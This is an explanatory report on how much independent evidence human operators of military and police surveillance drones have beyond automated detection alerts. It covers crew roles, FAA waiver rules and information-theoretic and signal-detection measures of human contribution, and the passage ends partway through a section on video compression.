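# How much independent information human overseers of automated surveillance drones have

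## How surveillance drones are flown and supervised

A surveillance drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries cameras or other sensors and sends what they record to people elsewhere. Armies use such drones to find vehicles and troops, police departments use them to look at the scene of an emergency call before officers arrive, and private firms use them to patrol industrial sites. The person on the ground who is responsible for what a drone does and finds is called the overseer, or the operator when sitting at the screen. Operators once flew the aircraft by hand and searched the video by eye. Software now does a growing part of both jobs and displays its findings as alerts, labels and tracks drawn over the video. When the software reports nothing, the operator has to decide how strongly that suggests nothing is there. That judgment depends on the operator's independent information, meaning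 evidence about the true situation beyond what the automated report conveys.

A police flight over St. Louis on November 4, 2026 is a small example of the problem. A resident of the Penrose neighborhood had called 911 about a man knocking on doors and moving through alleys. According to STL.News' *St. Louis Police Drone Responds to First 911 Call* (2026), operators in the department's crime center sent a drone, searched the streets and alleys with its camera and found nobody. Dispatch staff then reached the caller, who confirmed that the man had left. The police called off the officers on their way, which freed them for a domestic disturbance elsewhere.

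The screen could show the operators only that nobody fitting the description was visible in the places the camera covered, while it covered them. They could not tell whether the man had gone home, stepped under a porch or walked around a corner behind the aircraft, because the picture would have looked the same. The caller settled the matter by telephone, with evidence independent of the drone. The news account mentions no detection software. If the operators had been using some, a screen without an alert would have left open the same possibilities, and the software might also have failed to mark the man while he was in the picture. This kind of failure, in which the system raises no alert for a real threat, is called a silent miss.

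### Who looks at what

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American military drone that can stay in the air for more than twenty hours, has the most people operating it and watching its video. A pilot and a sensor operator sit side by side in a control station, which holds the consoles, displays and links a crew uses to fly a drone. The pilot monitors the flight instruments, the map and the state of the aircraft and its data link. The sensor operator steers the camera turret, switches between daylight and infrared, and keeps the camera on the subject of the mission. Analysts at other bases watch the same video and send the crew their observations, usually by text chat and often through an intelligence coordinator who works with the crew.

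Many people watch the drone's surveillance, but most of them see the same video. An analyst may catch a figure that the sensor operator overlooked, but if the turret is pointing at the wrong courtyard, nobody watching that video can see the right one. Analysts can also add intelligence from other sources, such as intercepted signals or another aircraft's video.

Police programs known as drone as first responder (DFR) need far fewer people. The drone waits in a dock, often on the roof of a police station or another city building, and software flies it to the address after an emergency call. Fernández reports in *Called 911?* that drones in New York fly themselves from station houses to selected calls and stream video to the responding officers' phones. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), says in Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras.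 Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* that these drones have no pilot, though "there is often a human person who is there to manage the feed." Legally there is still a pilot, but Lipton's description of the work is fair.

Player and Stoltz, who work for the drone maker Skydio, describe the screen it provides for pilots at a desk in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*. A map shows every drone, nearby air traffic and the boundaries of permitted airspace. Each airborne drone also has its own window with live video, flight data and alerts, and the pilot can take manual control with one click.

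Some operators, such as those in Cincinnati, also listen to 911 calls while the dispatcher is still taking them, so they know what the caller said before the drone arrives. Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* reports that the department called off a field officer "twenty-one percent of the time," according to its chief of staff, Kristen Cosgrove, who spoke at a conference session sponsored by Skydio. Typical cases were a collision where the cars had already gone or an obstruction that someone had already cleared. The figure counts saved trips, and it is much harder to find out how often somebody still needed help, since no officer went to look.

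El Español's *La guerra de Ucrania vista desde un dron de 600.000 dólares* (2024) describes a Ukrainian reconnaissance crew of three soldiers in a trench near Chasiv Yar, who spent ten hours a day at their screens flying a Polish-made FlyEye with a joystick. While searching the ruins of Bakhmut, they noticed a tank between two bombed buildings, partly under cover and draped in camouflage netting. They called in its coordinates to the artillery and watched the shell land about a minute later. One of the soldiers also had a phone app that showed drones located by radar, including a Russian Orlan close by. The app gave the crew evidence of dangers in the air that did not come from the FlyEye's camera, but it would not have shown them the tank.

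Such crews also remember earlier flights. In RBC-Ukraine's *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*, an October 2026 article on how machine vision eases operators' work, a project manager at the manufacturer TAF Industries explains that experienced crews fly over the same area for months. Their main task is to compare the live picture with the previous flight and notice fresh tracks, a new trench or a change in the landscape. A detector that processes each image separately does not make this comparison.

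The video also goes to command posts, where staff enter targets in Delta, Ukraine's digital battlefield map. According to an executive quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *"Очі" розвідки* ("The eyes of reconnaissance"), image interpreters later review the recording and can find vehicles or positions that nobody noticed live. This review is a useful safeguard, but it is also evidence that people watching the raw feed, the sensor output before any software has selected or labeled anything, miss things without realizing it.

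### What US rules allow

American police fly dock-launched drones under exceptions to federal flight rules. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that Part 107, which covers most commercial drones, requires someone to keep the aircraft in sight throughout the flight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Police departments usually get a waiver from parts of the general flight rules in Part 91 instead. Those rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft from the cockpit, which a remote pilot cannot do.

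In April 2025 the FAA introduced a quick procedure with standard checklists for granting this waiver. In the previous seven years or so, it had granted 976 waivers for first-responder drones. By February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies held a waiver under the new procedure, according to records that EFF obtained. Some of those agencies have not started a program, so the number flying drones under the waiver is smaller.

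The conditions of the FAA waiver affect what an operator can know. FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) describes two versions. About 87 percent of applicants fit the first, which generally keeps the drone at or below 200 feet or close to a building or other obstacle. The remaining 13 percent or so have equipment that detects other aircraft, and they may fly higher. The FAA encourages but does not require visual observers, who stand outdoors and watch the sky around the drone. A department that flies without them needs fewer staff but loses the only crew member who could see the drone without using its data link. In the low-altitude version, the drone carries a receiver for the position signals that other aircraft broadcast, so the receiver does not detect aircraft that broadcast nothing.

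There is no single national limit on how many drones one person may supervise. The standard waiver is based on one pilot per drone, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). By late March 2026, fourteen organizations, thirteen of them police or sheriff's departments, had permission for one pilot to run up to four Skydio drones at once. Player and Stoltz call the process for getting that permission streamlined. But John Meehan of the FAA said at a conference that the agency reviews each system separately and typically stops at about four drones per pilot (Zoldi, *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*). Private security can go above four, and Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports an approval for six.

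Applicants have to show that flying extra aircraft does not make a midair collision or an injury on the ground more likely, and that the pilot can keep track of all the aircraft. These requirements concern flight safety, so a pilot might well meet them while paying little attention to what three of the four cameras show.

Part 108, a general rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, is close but not yet in force. The FAA proposed it in August 2025 and must by law issue the final version by December 7, 2026. In early December, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the text had been under White House review since July.

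### Automated flight and automated detection

A drone can be called "autonomous" because software flies it or because software searches its images, and it can have either ability without the other.

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a model that divides the work into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the next one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and the camera. Automated flight takes over the two inner loops. Finding things belongs to the outermost loop, so a person may still have to do all of it even when the drone flies itself perfectly.

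Most of the reconnaissance drones that Ukrainian manufacturers described in October 2026 can fly a set route to an area of interest and return by themselves, RBC-Ukraine reports, but the operator has to observe, detect and identify what is there. Alternatively, a person can steer the aircraft while software highlights shapes that resemble vehicles or hidden positions, which TAF Industries describes as a backup for tired operators. Police drones are acquiring both automated flight and automated detection. Flock Safety has built license plate reading into its response drones, and Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* lists people, vehicles, bags and weapons among the things video analysis can detect.

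Automated flight can help overseers get independent information, since an operator who no longer has to steer has more time to watch the camera picture. Automated detection may have the opposite effect, because it gives the operator a reason to stop watching. Claims about how many drones a person can "supervise" often don't make clear whether that person is also watching the picture. In experiments by Porat and colleagues, experienced military operators could supervise up to 15 drones when they only had to check readings on the health of the aircraft, but at most three when they also had to manage the mission and the camera.

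### Approvals, alerts and misses

An operator is "in the loop" if the system needs their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they stop it. Older research uses the similar terms "management by consent" and "management by exception". Porat and colleagues cite a simulator study in which operators searching for targets did better with management by consent than with management by exception or manual control.

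In both arrangements, the operator responds to something the system has proposed. The operator can refuse to confirm a wrong target or halt a drone that is following the wrong car. But if the system misses a target and raises no alert, the operator has nothing to refuse or halt. Requiring human approval for every action therefore doesn't protect against such misses, however strictly people apply the rule.

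An alert can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one:

| | Threat present | No threat present |
|---|---|---|
| System raises an alert | Hit | False alarm |
| System stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

Detection software typically scores each object or patch of the image by how closely it resembles what the software is meant to detect. It raises an alert when the score passes a set level, the alert threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

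In a hypothetical example, a drone films 1,000 scenes, 10 of which contain a threat. With a low alert threshold, the software detects 9 of the threats and raises 100 false alarms, while with a high threshold it detects 6 and raises 10 false alarms. The high threshold is much easier on the operator, who can check 16 alerts with some care but will soon tire of checking 109. However, it leaves four threats in the scenes without alerts, compared with one at the low threshold.

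The operator is also poorly placed to notice the change. By checking alerts, the operator separates the hits from the false alarms in the top row of the table and quickly learns how often the software's alerts are false. Separating the misses from the correct silences in the bottom row requires examining scenes the software did not flag, or hearing about them from someone else.

### Watching video or answering notifications

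Whether operators will keep examining those scenes is an open question among drone makers. Eduard Lysenko, an executive at the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Industries, told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that all drones would move toward more autonomy and more use of AI. Lysenko said it remained to be seen whether the operator would have to watch the video constantly or would respond to a notification from the system. This is one executive's description, but the pressure toward autonomy is general. TAF Industries says that people wear out and that training new operators takes time.

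The same article predicts that within a few years automatic systems will find and follow targets in certain sectors, while a person confirms each target the algorithm has chosen and decides whether to strike. That person would have no part in decisions about targets the algorithm did not choose, unless they were also watching the video or someone else told them about those targets.

When the software reports nothing, what an overseer can know therefore depends on which of three levels of access they have. At the first level, the operator sees only the automated report, as someone who answers notifications does. At the second, the operator can also watch and search the raw feed, within the limits of the camera. At the third, the operator also has evidence from a source other than the drone's own sensors, such as a radar, another aircraft or a person on the ground. The St. Louis operators were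 at the third level once dispatch had reached the caller.

The same crew can be at different levels for different threats at the same moment. With the radar app, the soldiers near Chasiv Yar were at the third level for enemy drones, but they had only their camera for the tank in the ruins. The level can also be lower in practice than the equipment allows. A police pilot with four video windows open has the raw feed from all four drones, but if the pilot is busy with one, only an alert is likely to draw attention to the other three.

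## Measuring what an overseer knows beyond the automated report

What a police drone pilot knows beyond the automated report can be measured by how much uncertainty the pilot's own observation removes once that report is known. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, has a standard way to calculate this. Counting the video windows on the pilot's screen doesn't measure it, and neither does the pilot's accuracy, since a person who repeats every alert is exactly as accurate as the software.

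### Information beyond the report

Call the true state of the scene S. In the simplest case it has two values, threat and no threat. Call the automated report A, counting silence as one of the possible reports, and call the operator's own observation H. The operator's independent information is then

I(S; H | A)

or, in words, the information that H carries about S once A is known. To calculate it, take the average uncertainty about S for someone who has only the report, and subtract the average uncertainty for someone who has both the report and the operator's observation. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The result is never negative, because an ideal reasoner can always ignore a useless observation.

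If the operator sees only alerts and has no other evidence about the scene, everything they believe about it comes from A, perhaps with some guesswork. Two scenes with the same report look identical to this operator even if only one contains a threat, so I(S; H | A) is zero. A veteran may interpret the report better than a novice, for instance by remembering how often such alerts turn out to be false, but this adds no evidence about the scene at hand. The general rule that processing a message cannot add information about the thing it describes is called the data-processing inequality.

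An operator who sees the raw feed can have information that the automated report lacks, even though the operator and the software share one camera. The software reduces the video, V, to a few boxes and labels, discarding most of what V contains. The operator looks at V directly and may notice something the software discarded, such as fresh tracks leading into a hedge. Because H now depends on V by a route that doesn't pass through A, I(S; H | A) can be positive.

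An operator who has only the video can gain at most I(S; V | A), which is all the information the video contains about the scene beyond the report. Raising that limit requires evidence from outside the video, such as what the St. Louis caller said or a crew's memory of earlier flights.

I(S; H | A) is an average over alerts and silences, so it can be badly misleading about silent misses. Consider again the hypothetical detector with a low alert threshold, which found 9 of the 10 threats in 1,000 scenes and raised 100 false alarms. Its report leaves about 45 bits of uncertainty over the 109 alerts, since most of them are false, and about 11 bits over the 891 silent scenes, one of which contains a threat. If each alert comes with a picture of the flagged object and an operator judges all 109 pictures correctly, that removes four-fifths of the total uncertainty, but the operator learns nothing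 about the threat the software missed. The relevant part of the average for finding silent misses is therefore the part where A is silence.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define a similar quantity for human work with AI in general, but with the roles reversed. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, they measure the value of an AI system's signal to a person who already has their own information. This value is the reduction in expected loss from wrong decisions if the person uses the signal in the best possible way. For a yes-or-no question scored by logarithmic loss, a common scoring rule, it equals the signal's information in bits, so swapping the person and the machine gives I(S; H | A).

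*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes that exchange explicit. It takes the AI predictions as given and measures how much human decisions could add to them, using a task-specific payoff. Unlike bits, a payoff accounts for consequences. Overlooking an abandoned car and overlooking an air defense launcher may leave the same number of bits unresolved but have very different consequences.

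### When people and software miss the same threats

Suppose that 1,000 scenes contain 100 threats, and that neither the software nor the operator raises false alarms. The software reports 90 of the threats, and an operator searching the raw feed alone would find 70. Together they find 90 plus however many the operator finds of the 10 that the software missed.

| Operator's situation | Found among the 90 reported | Found among the 10 silent misses | Found together | Chance of a threat in a scene where neither found one |
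|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feed, misses independent of the software's | 63 | 7 | 97 | 1 in 301 |
| Raw feed, misses mostly shared with the software | 68 | 2 | 92 | about 1 in 114 |
| Alerts only | not applicable | 0 | 90 | 1 in 91 |

If the operator's misses are independent of the software's, the threats the software missed are no harder for the operator to find than any others, and the operator finds 70 percent of them. The operator might find only 2 of them if whatever made the software miss a threat also tends to make a person miss it.

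Someone who has only the report starts with about 79 bits of uncertainty about the 910 silent scenes. The operator whose misses are independent of the software's removes about 50 of those bits, or 63 percent. The operator who mostly shares the software's misses removes about 13, or 17 percent.

Working alone, the operator would find 70 threats in either of the raw-feed cases. A test of the operator alone would therefore produce the same score for someone who recovers most of the silent misses and someone who recovers hardly any. A less accurate operator can even add more to the software's detections. Someone who finds only 30 threats alone would bring the total to 99 if 9 of those 30 were among the software's 10 misses.

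People and software watching the same video probably miss many of the same things. A vehicle that covers a dozen pixels is hard for either to recognize, and so is one under a net that breaks up its outline. But people also use context that a detector may ignore. Measuring how much their misses overlap for a particular kind of threat requires comparing people and detectors in the field.

### Correlated observers

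Real evidence comes in degrees, whereas the example treats every threat as either found or missed. Signal detection theory is the usual way to handle this. In this theory, an observer rates how much each scene looks like a threat. Detection sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average ratings of threats and harmless scenes, in standard deviations. An observer with a d′ of zero is guessing, and one with a d′ of 3 rarely confuses threats with harmless scenes.

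Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied this theory to a person who works with an automated alarm in a factory, a cockpit or a power plant. They modeled the person and the alarm as two noisy channels whose noise is partly correlated. If an ideal decision-maker could combine the full ratings of two such channels, with sensitivities d1 and d2, the sensitivity of the pair would follow from a standard formula:

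d′² = (d1² + d2² − 2ρd1d2) / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two ratings among threats only or among harmless scenes only. Two good observers agree most of the time because both are right, so ρ is restricted to one kind of scene to measure how much they make the same errors.

If the operator and the software each have a sensitivity of 1.5, the pair reaches 2.12 when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, 1.73 when it is 0.5, and 1.54 when it is 0.9. If the crew accepts false alarms on 10 percent of harmless scenes, one observer finds 59 percent of the threats. The pair finds 80 percent if their errors are independent, 67 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and 60 percent at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, adding the second observer therefore costs a full salary and finds about one more threat in a hundred.

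When one partner is less sensitive than the other, the weaker one stops adding information at a lower correlation than an equal partner would. If the software's sensitivity is 2.3 and the operator's is 1, the operator adds nothing at a correlation of about 0.43, the ratio of the two sensitivities. According to the formula, the pair improves again at higher correlations, because an ideal decision-maker could use the operator's rating to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. That requires knowing exactly how the two sets of errors are related, and a crew seems unlikely to manage it in practice.

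The formula also assumes that both observers pass on their full ratings, but most detection software shows only whether the rating passed the alert threshold. This loses information, so the real ceiling is lower. The pair's performance also depends on where the threshold is set. Sorkin and Woods found that the setting that works best for an alarm alone isn't the best one for the alarm and the person together. The best setting for the pair depends on the person's monitoring strategy and workload, and a poor one can confine the pair to a narrow range of results.

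Elvers and ElRif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how correlation between a person's information and an automated alarm's affects their joint performance. Participants used the alarm to help them watch a system for abnormal states while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The information available to the person and to the alarm was independent, partly independent or dependent. Joint sensitivity fell as their information became more dependent. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and ElRif thought were probably more typical of real work. Drone surveillance seems a clear example, since the software and the operator usually receive the same video.

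In a more recent experiment with a numerical detection task, correlated observations did not change how efficiently people used an aid overall. This is compatible with the earlier result if efficiency means performance relative to the best possible, because correlation also lowers the best possible performance.

People fall short of that ideal even without the problem of correlation. In the experiments of *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), people with an automated aid performed about as well as the two least efficient collaboration models in the comparison, and far below the statistical ideal. Their performance was similar whether the aid gave a graded judgment or a yes or no. Values such as 2.12 are therefore upper limits, and an operator will probably add less to the software than they imply.

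Ignoring the correlation can do more damage than underusing an observer. A medical example from Amin and colleagues applies easily to drone surveillance. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 contains a threat, and that the software and the operator each flag 70 percent of threats and 1 percent of harmless scenes. After one flag, the chance of a threat is 6.5 percent. After two flags with independent errors, it is 83.1 percent. But if the operator has just repeated the software's alert, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5 percent. A commander who hears that the software flagged a building and the operator confirmed it needs to know which case applies.

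This mistake is called correlation neglect, and earlier experiments by other researchers found that people commonly make it. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who neglects correlation counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak but informative AI signal makes the person's decisions worse than no signal would. When the overlap is large, the person never gains from AI assistance, however capable the AI becomes.

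The same model helps show what happens to an overseer as detectors improve. It represents the available evidence as a pool of many small cues, and the person and the AI system each average some of them. The model defines overlap as the fraction of the AI system's cues that the person also has, but an overseer's independent information depends on the fraction of the overseer's cues that the AI system also has. If the AI system uses 50 cues, the overseer uses 10, and they share 8, the overlap is only 16 percent even though the AI system already has 80 percent of the overseer's cues.

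Once the software uses all the operator's cues, the operator's estimate is the software's estimate with noise added, so it adds no information. Better detection software brings the operator closer to this point if everything the operator knows comes from the video. Cues from elsewhere, such as a phone call, stay independent until the software has access to them too.

### How much the operator changes the outcome

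Several of these quantities are hard to observe. An outsider can't see what an operator has noticed, but a log does contain what the software classified and what finally happened. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use such data to measure a person's causal responsibility, meaning the person's unique share in determining what a human-machine system does. Their formula is

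Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the software's classification and Z is the action finally taken. The letter H in front of a bracket stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and has nothing to do with the operator's observation. The denominator is how unpredictable the action is to someone with no information about the case. The numerator is how unpredictable it remains to someone who knows what the software decided. An operator who always follows the software scores 0, and one whose decisions have no connection with the software's scores 1.

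Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless and leaves the final decision about each one to a human operator. They assumed the operator is rational and knows how good the software is. They also assumed the operator and the software observe uncorrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature.

Under these assumptions, the human share falls below 20 percent when the software's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and it is very close to zero when the ratio exceeds three. This happens even though the person makes the final decision on every object, because a rational operator who knows that the software is much better will nearly always agree with it. When the two are equally sensitive, the human share is 60 to 80 percent if both are poor and 40 to 60 percent if both are good. The score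 is the same whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, because information flows the same way in both arrangements.

The assumption of uncorrelated observations fits a crew with a separate radar much better than one that watches the same video as its software. With shared video, the operator's judgments are easier to predict from the software's, so the human share would probably be smaller still. The model also assumes that the system detects every object and can only misclassify it. The modeled operator can overrule a classification of "harmless", but a drone operator has no classification to overrule when a figure never appears on the screen.

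In a small example, software flags 100 of 1,000 scenes. The operator rejects 20 of the flags and adds 10 scenes the software did not flag, so the crew acts on 90. The entropy of the final action is about 0.436 bits per scene. Knowing which scenes the software flagged reduces this to about 0.151 bits. That uncertainty remains because the operator overrode the software on 20 percent of the flagged scenes and 1.1 percent of the others. The score is 0.151 divided by 0.436, or about 0.35.

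This calculation does not use the true state of the scenes. If all 20 rejected flags were false alarms and all 10 added scenes contained threats, the operator has considerable independent information and scores 0.35. An operator with no independent information who picked the same numbers of scenes at random would get the same score. An operator who notices a tank in an unflagged scene but cannot add it to the target list has information missing from the software's report, yet scores 0. Resp(Z) measures influence, and it is evidence of knowledge only when someone has also checked whether the operator's changes were right.

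Douer and Meyer's own experiments support this. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compared the model with how people behaved. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors and used the height of a rectangle to judge whether an item was defective. An automated indicator also classified each item by showing red or green. The experimenters varied the indicator's sensitivity and the students' own, which they set by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two indicators, and the results came from the second half of each set, after the student had time to learn.

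| Student's sensitivity | Indicator's sensitivity | Human share predicted | Human share measured | Joint sensitivity reached | Best possible joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The model was close in two of the four conditions and off by 13 percentage points in another. It failed clearly in the fourth, where students were poor at the task and had a good indicator. They should have relied almost entirely on the indicator, but they kept almost half of the influence because they overestimated their own ability. Their joint sensitivity was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the indicator alone, so they would have done better to copy the indicator.

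A second experiment, with 30 students, repeated that condition and found almost the same excess, a measured human share of 43 percent against the predicted 12. The same students then used an equally sensitive indicator with a much lower alert threshold, which caught nearly every defective item but also turned red for 65 percent of the good ones. The human share rose to 85 percent, although the students could see no more than before and the only change was how often the indicator disagreed with them. A drone program that lowers its alert threshold might likewise see its operators overrule the software more often and wrongly conclude that oversight has improved.

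Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured shares across the six experimental conditions. The predictions ordered the conditions very well, but a correlation can be this high even when predictions are far off, as they were for the weak students with the good indicator. The students were quite good at judging their own contribution, though their judgments depended mostly on how good they thought the indicator was. The experiment did not test the case of shared evidence, because the instructions described an indicator that classified each item independently.

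### Comparing decisions with the truth

Finding out whether an operator's changes reflect knowledge requires comparing them with what was really there. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test of whether an expert's judgments contain information about the outcome that is absent from an algorithm's inputs. The test does not require a model of how the expert thinks.

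The test pairs cases that look identical to the algorithm. For each pair, it tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgments, then counts the expert's errors again. If the expert has no information beyond the algorithm's inputs, the swapped judgments should be about as accurate as the real ones. If the swaps nearly always make the judgments worse, the expert was telling apart cases that the algorithm could not.

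Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess such patients with a risk score based on nine measurements, including pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. The doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were right for 55 percent of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79 percent. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because they were deliberately cautious. They admitted 99 percent of the patients who turned out to need care, while the rule would have admitted only 73 percent.

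The swap test gave a very different impression of the doctors. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical measurements, exchanging the two decisions would have made the result worse in 42 pairs, better in 2, and no different in the rest. A split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the doctors evidently used information that the nine measurements did not contain. One possible example is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out but a doctor can ask about.

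The same method could test a drone operator. An auditor would pair scenes that got the same internal score and no alert from the software, then check whether the operator marked the ones that contained a threat. Matching scenes on the software's score directly tests whether I(S; H | A) is above zero. Matching them on the complete video would be a stricter test, but hardly any two videos are alike, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't scale naturally to inputs with so many dimensions.

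The test is hard to run in practice. Unless testers have placed the targets themselves, the auditor needs to know whether silent scenes contained a threat, including those where the operator saw nothing and nobody went to look. Operators' decisions can also change the outcome. If a mark on the screen brings a patrol car and the suspect leaves before it arrives, a correct mark looks like a false alarm. The test also needs a lot of data. Only 44 of the 1,000 hospital pairs were informative, although about 42 percent of all patients had an outcome that justified admission. If only 1 percent of silent scenes contain a threat, informative pairs will be much rarer, so a negative result from a short trial would be very weak evidence that the operator knows nothing beyond the automated report. A positive result would establish that the operator knows something extra, but it wouldn't measure how much.

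Double-observer counting is a simpler method that estimates how many threats everyone missed. Ecologists use it to count animals from aircraft. Suppose the software finds 80 real threats in a set of recordings. A person who searches the same recordings without seeing the software's results finds 70, and 60 of these are among the software's 80. The software found 60 of the person's 70, or 86 percent. If it found the same proportion of all threats, then its 80 are 86 percent of the total, and the total is 80 × 70 / 60, or about 93. The two observers found 90 different threats between them, so both missed about 3. With counts this small, sampling error alone is about 2 in either direction.

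The estimate depends on the misses being independent. In the earlier example with 100 threats, the software found 90 and the operator 70. With independent misses, they had 63 in common, and the formula gives 90 × 70 / 63 = 100. With mostly shared misses, they had 68 in common, and the formula gives about 93. Together they had found 92, so the estimate would imply that about one threat was still missing when there were eight. Shared difficulty increases the overlap between the two observers, which makes both appear more thorough than they are.

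The search also has to be blind for this reason. If the person can see the alerts, they will find some threats only because the software flagged them, which increases the overlap. In the extreme case, the person sees only the alerts, so all 70 threats they confirm are among the software's 80. The formula then gives 80 × 70 / 70 = 80, which implies that the software missed nothing, regardless of how many threats it actually missed.

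## What the sensors record and what reaches the operator's screen

An operator can find a silent miss (a threat the software failed to flag) only if the threat appears on the screen, no matter how carefully they look. The screen shows far less than what lies below the drone. The sensor may be unable to register the threat, or the camera may be pointing elsewhere. Even when the camera captures the threat, the picture may be too big for the radio link, and software on the aircraft may leave out the part that shows it.

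### What each sensor can register

Most surveillance drones carry a daylight camera and an infrared one, usually in the same turret. Larger military aircraft may also carry radar, radio receivers or a wide-area camera.

| Sensor | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Can an operator interpret it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | Color, shape, fresh tracks | Anything in darkness, below cloud or under netting | Yes |
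| Infrared camera | Warm bodies and engines, day or night | Fine detail, and objects as cool as their surroundings | Yes, with practice |
| Imaging radar | Terrain and metal objects through cloud, smoke and darkness | Color, and most details that would identify a person | Only with specialist training |
| Moving-target radar | Vehicles in motion over a large region | Anything that stops | No, software produces the dots on the map |
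| Radio receiver | Transmitters, including hidden ones | Anyone who isn't transmitting | No, it takes software or a signals specialist |
| Wide-area camera | Movement across a whole town at once | Fine detail | Yes, but only a small part at a time |

The project manager at TAF Industries told RBC-Ukraine that daylight and thermal cameras complement each other. By day the operator can study the landscape closely, but nets and folds in the ground easily hide a vehicle. Night crews rely on thermal cameras, which show much less detail, but a running engine, a dugout or a group of infantry stands out sharply against the cold ground. A tank that has stood under a net until its engine went cold may well go undetected by both.

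An imaging radar sends out pulses as the drone flies along and combines the echoes from many positions into one picture. The picture looks like a photograph, but a bright patch is a strong echo, not necessarily a light-colored surface, and tall buildings seem to lean toward the aircraft. Moving-target radar detects things that are approaching or receding by the small change in the frequency of their echoes. It can follow traffic over a wide region, but a truck that parks vanishes from the display, and the dot for a tank looks much like the dot for a bus. Radar at sea has the same limitation. Simon Olsen of the Australian company Sentient Vision, who was selling a camera system as an alternative, rightly says that it is good at showing where something is but can't show what it is.

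A radio receiver can pick up a transmitter inside a building or under trees, where no camera would find it. Hardly anyone could make sense of the raw signal, so software first sorts it into a list of transmitters and directions. The first thing an operator can understand from a radio receiver or moving-target radar is therefore an automated report, and access to the raw feed adds very little to it.

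One sensor on an aircraft can also interfere with another. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, described a new camera for the Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone, that gave off strong electromagnetic interference in a test chamber. The interference could make the drone's signals receiver register signals that weren't there. An operator who took such a false signal as confirmation of something in the camera picture would be relying on the camera for both pieces of evidence.

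### The view through a soda straw

To make out a person from several kilometers up, the sensor operator has to zoom in until the picture covers very little ground. People usually compare this to looking through a soda straw. FlightGlobal reported in July 2014 that critics had complained about this in the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, which had a single sensor with a narrow field of view.

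Suppose that a drone 6 km up points its camera straight down, with a field of view 1° wide. The width of the ground in the picture is

2 × 6,000 m × tan(0.5°) ≈ 105 m

and on a widescreen display the picture is about 59 m from top to bottom. That makes about 6,200 square meters. A search area of 10 by 10 km contains 100 million square meters, so the operator sees roughly one part in 16,000 of it. If the camera spent five seconds on each patch and the patches never overlapped, one pass over the area would take more than 22 hours.

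Seeing clearly that one patch is empty gives almost no evidence about the rest of the area. If there is a 50 percent chance that a vehicle is somewhere in the area, and every position is equally likely, finding one patch empty lowers that chance to 49.998 percent.

Zooming out shows more ground in less detail. A field of view 30° wide covers about 3.2 by 1.8 km, or one-seventeenth of the area. If the picture is 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.7 meters of ground, and a person seen from above is smaller than a pixel. At 1°, a pixel covers about 5 centimeters.

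What the operator can know depends mostly on where the camera points. On a Reaper, the sensor operator controls the camera. When a police drone responds to an emergency call, the address given in the call largely determines its first view.

A narrow picture can mislead viewers about what the aircraft is doing. One pilot in a study by Hobbs and Null, in *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, described using the movable camera while landing to check that turns were clear. When the sensor operator moved the camera, the aircraft appeared to be turning, and the pilot had to concentrate on not reacting.

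### Compression, delay and link capacity

The drone compresses its video before sending it, mainly by discarding fine detail and describing how each frame differs from the one before. This heavily degrades small objects, because a distant vehicle may consist entirely of fine detail. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) compares pictures of the same vehicles cut from heavily compressed video and from separately sent still images. The vehicles broke up into blocks in the video, while the stills kept much more of the original structure.

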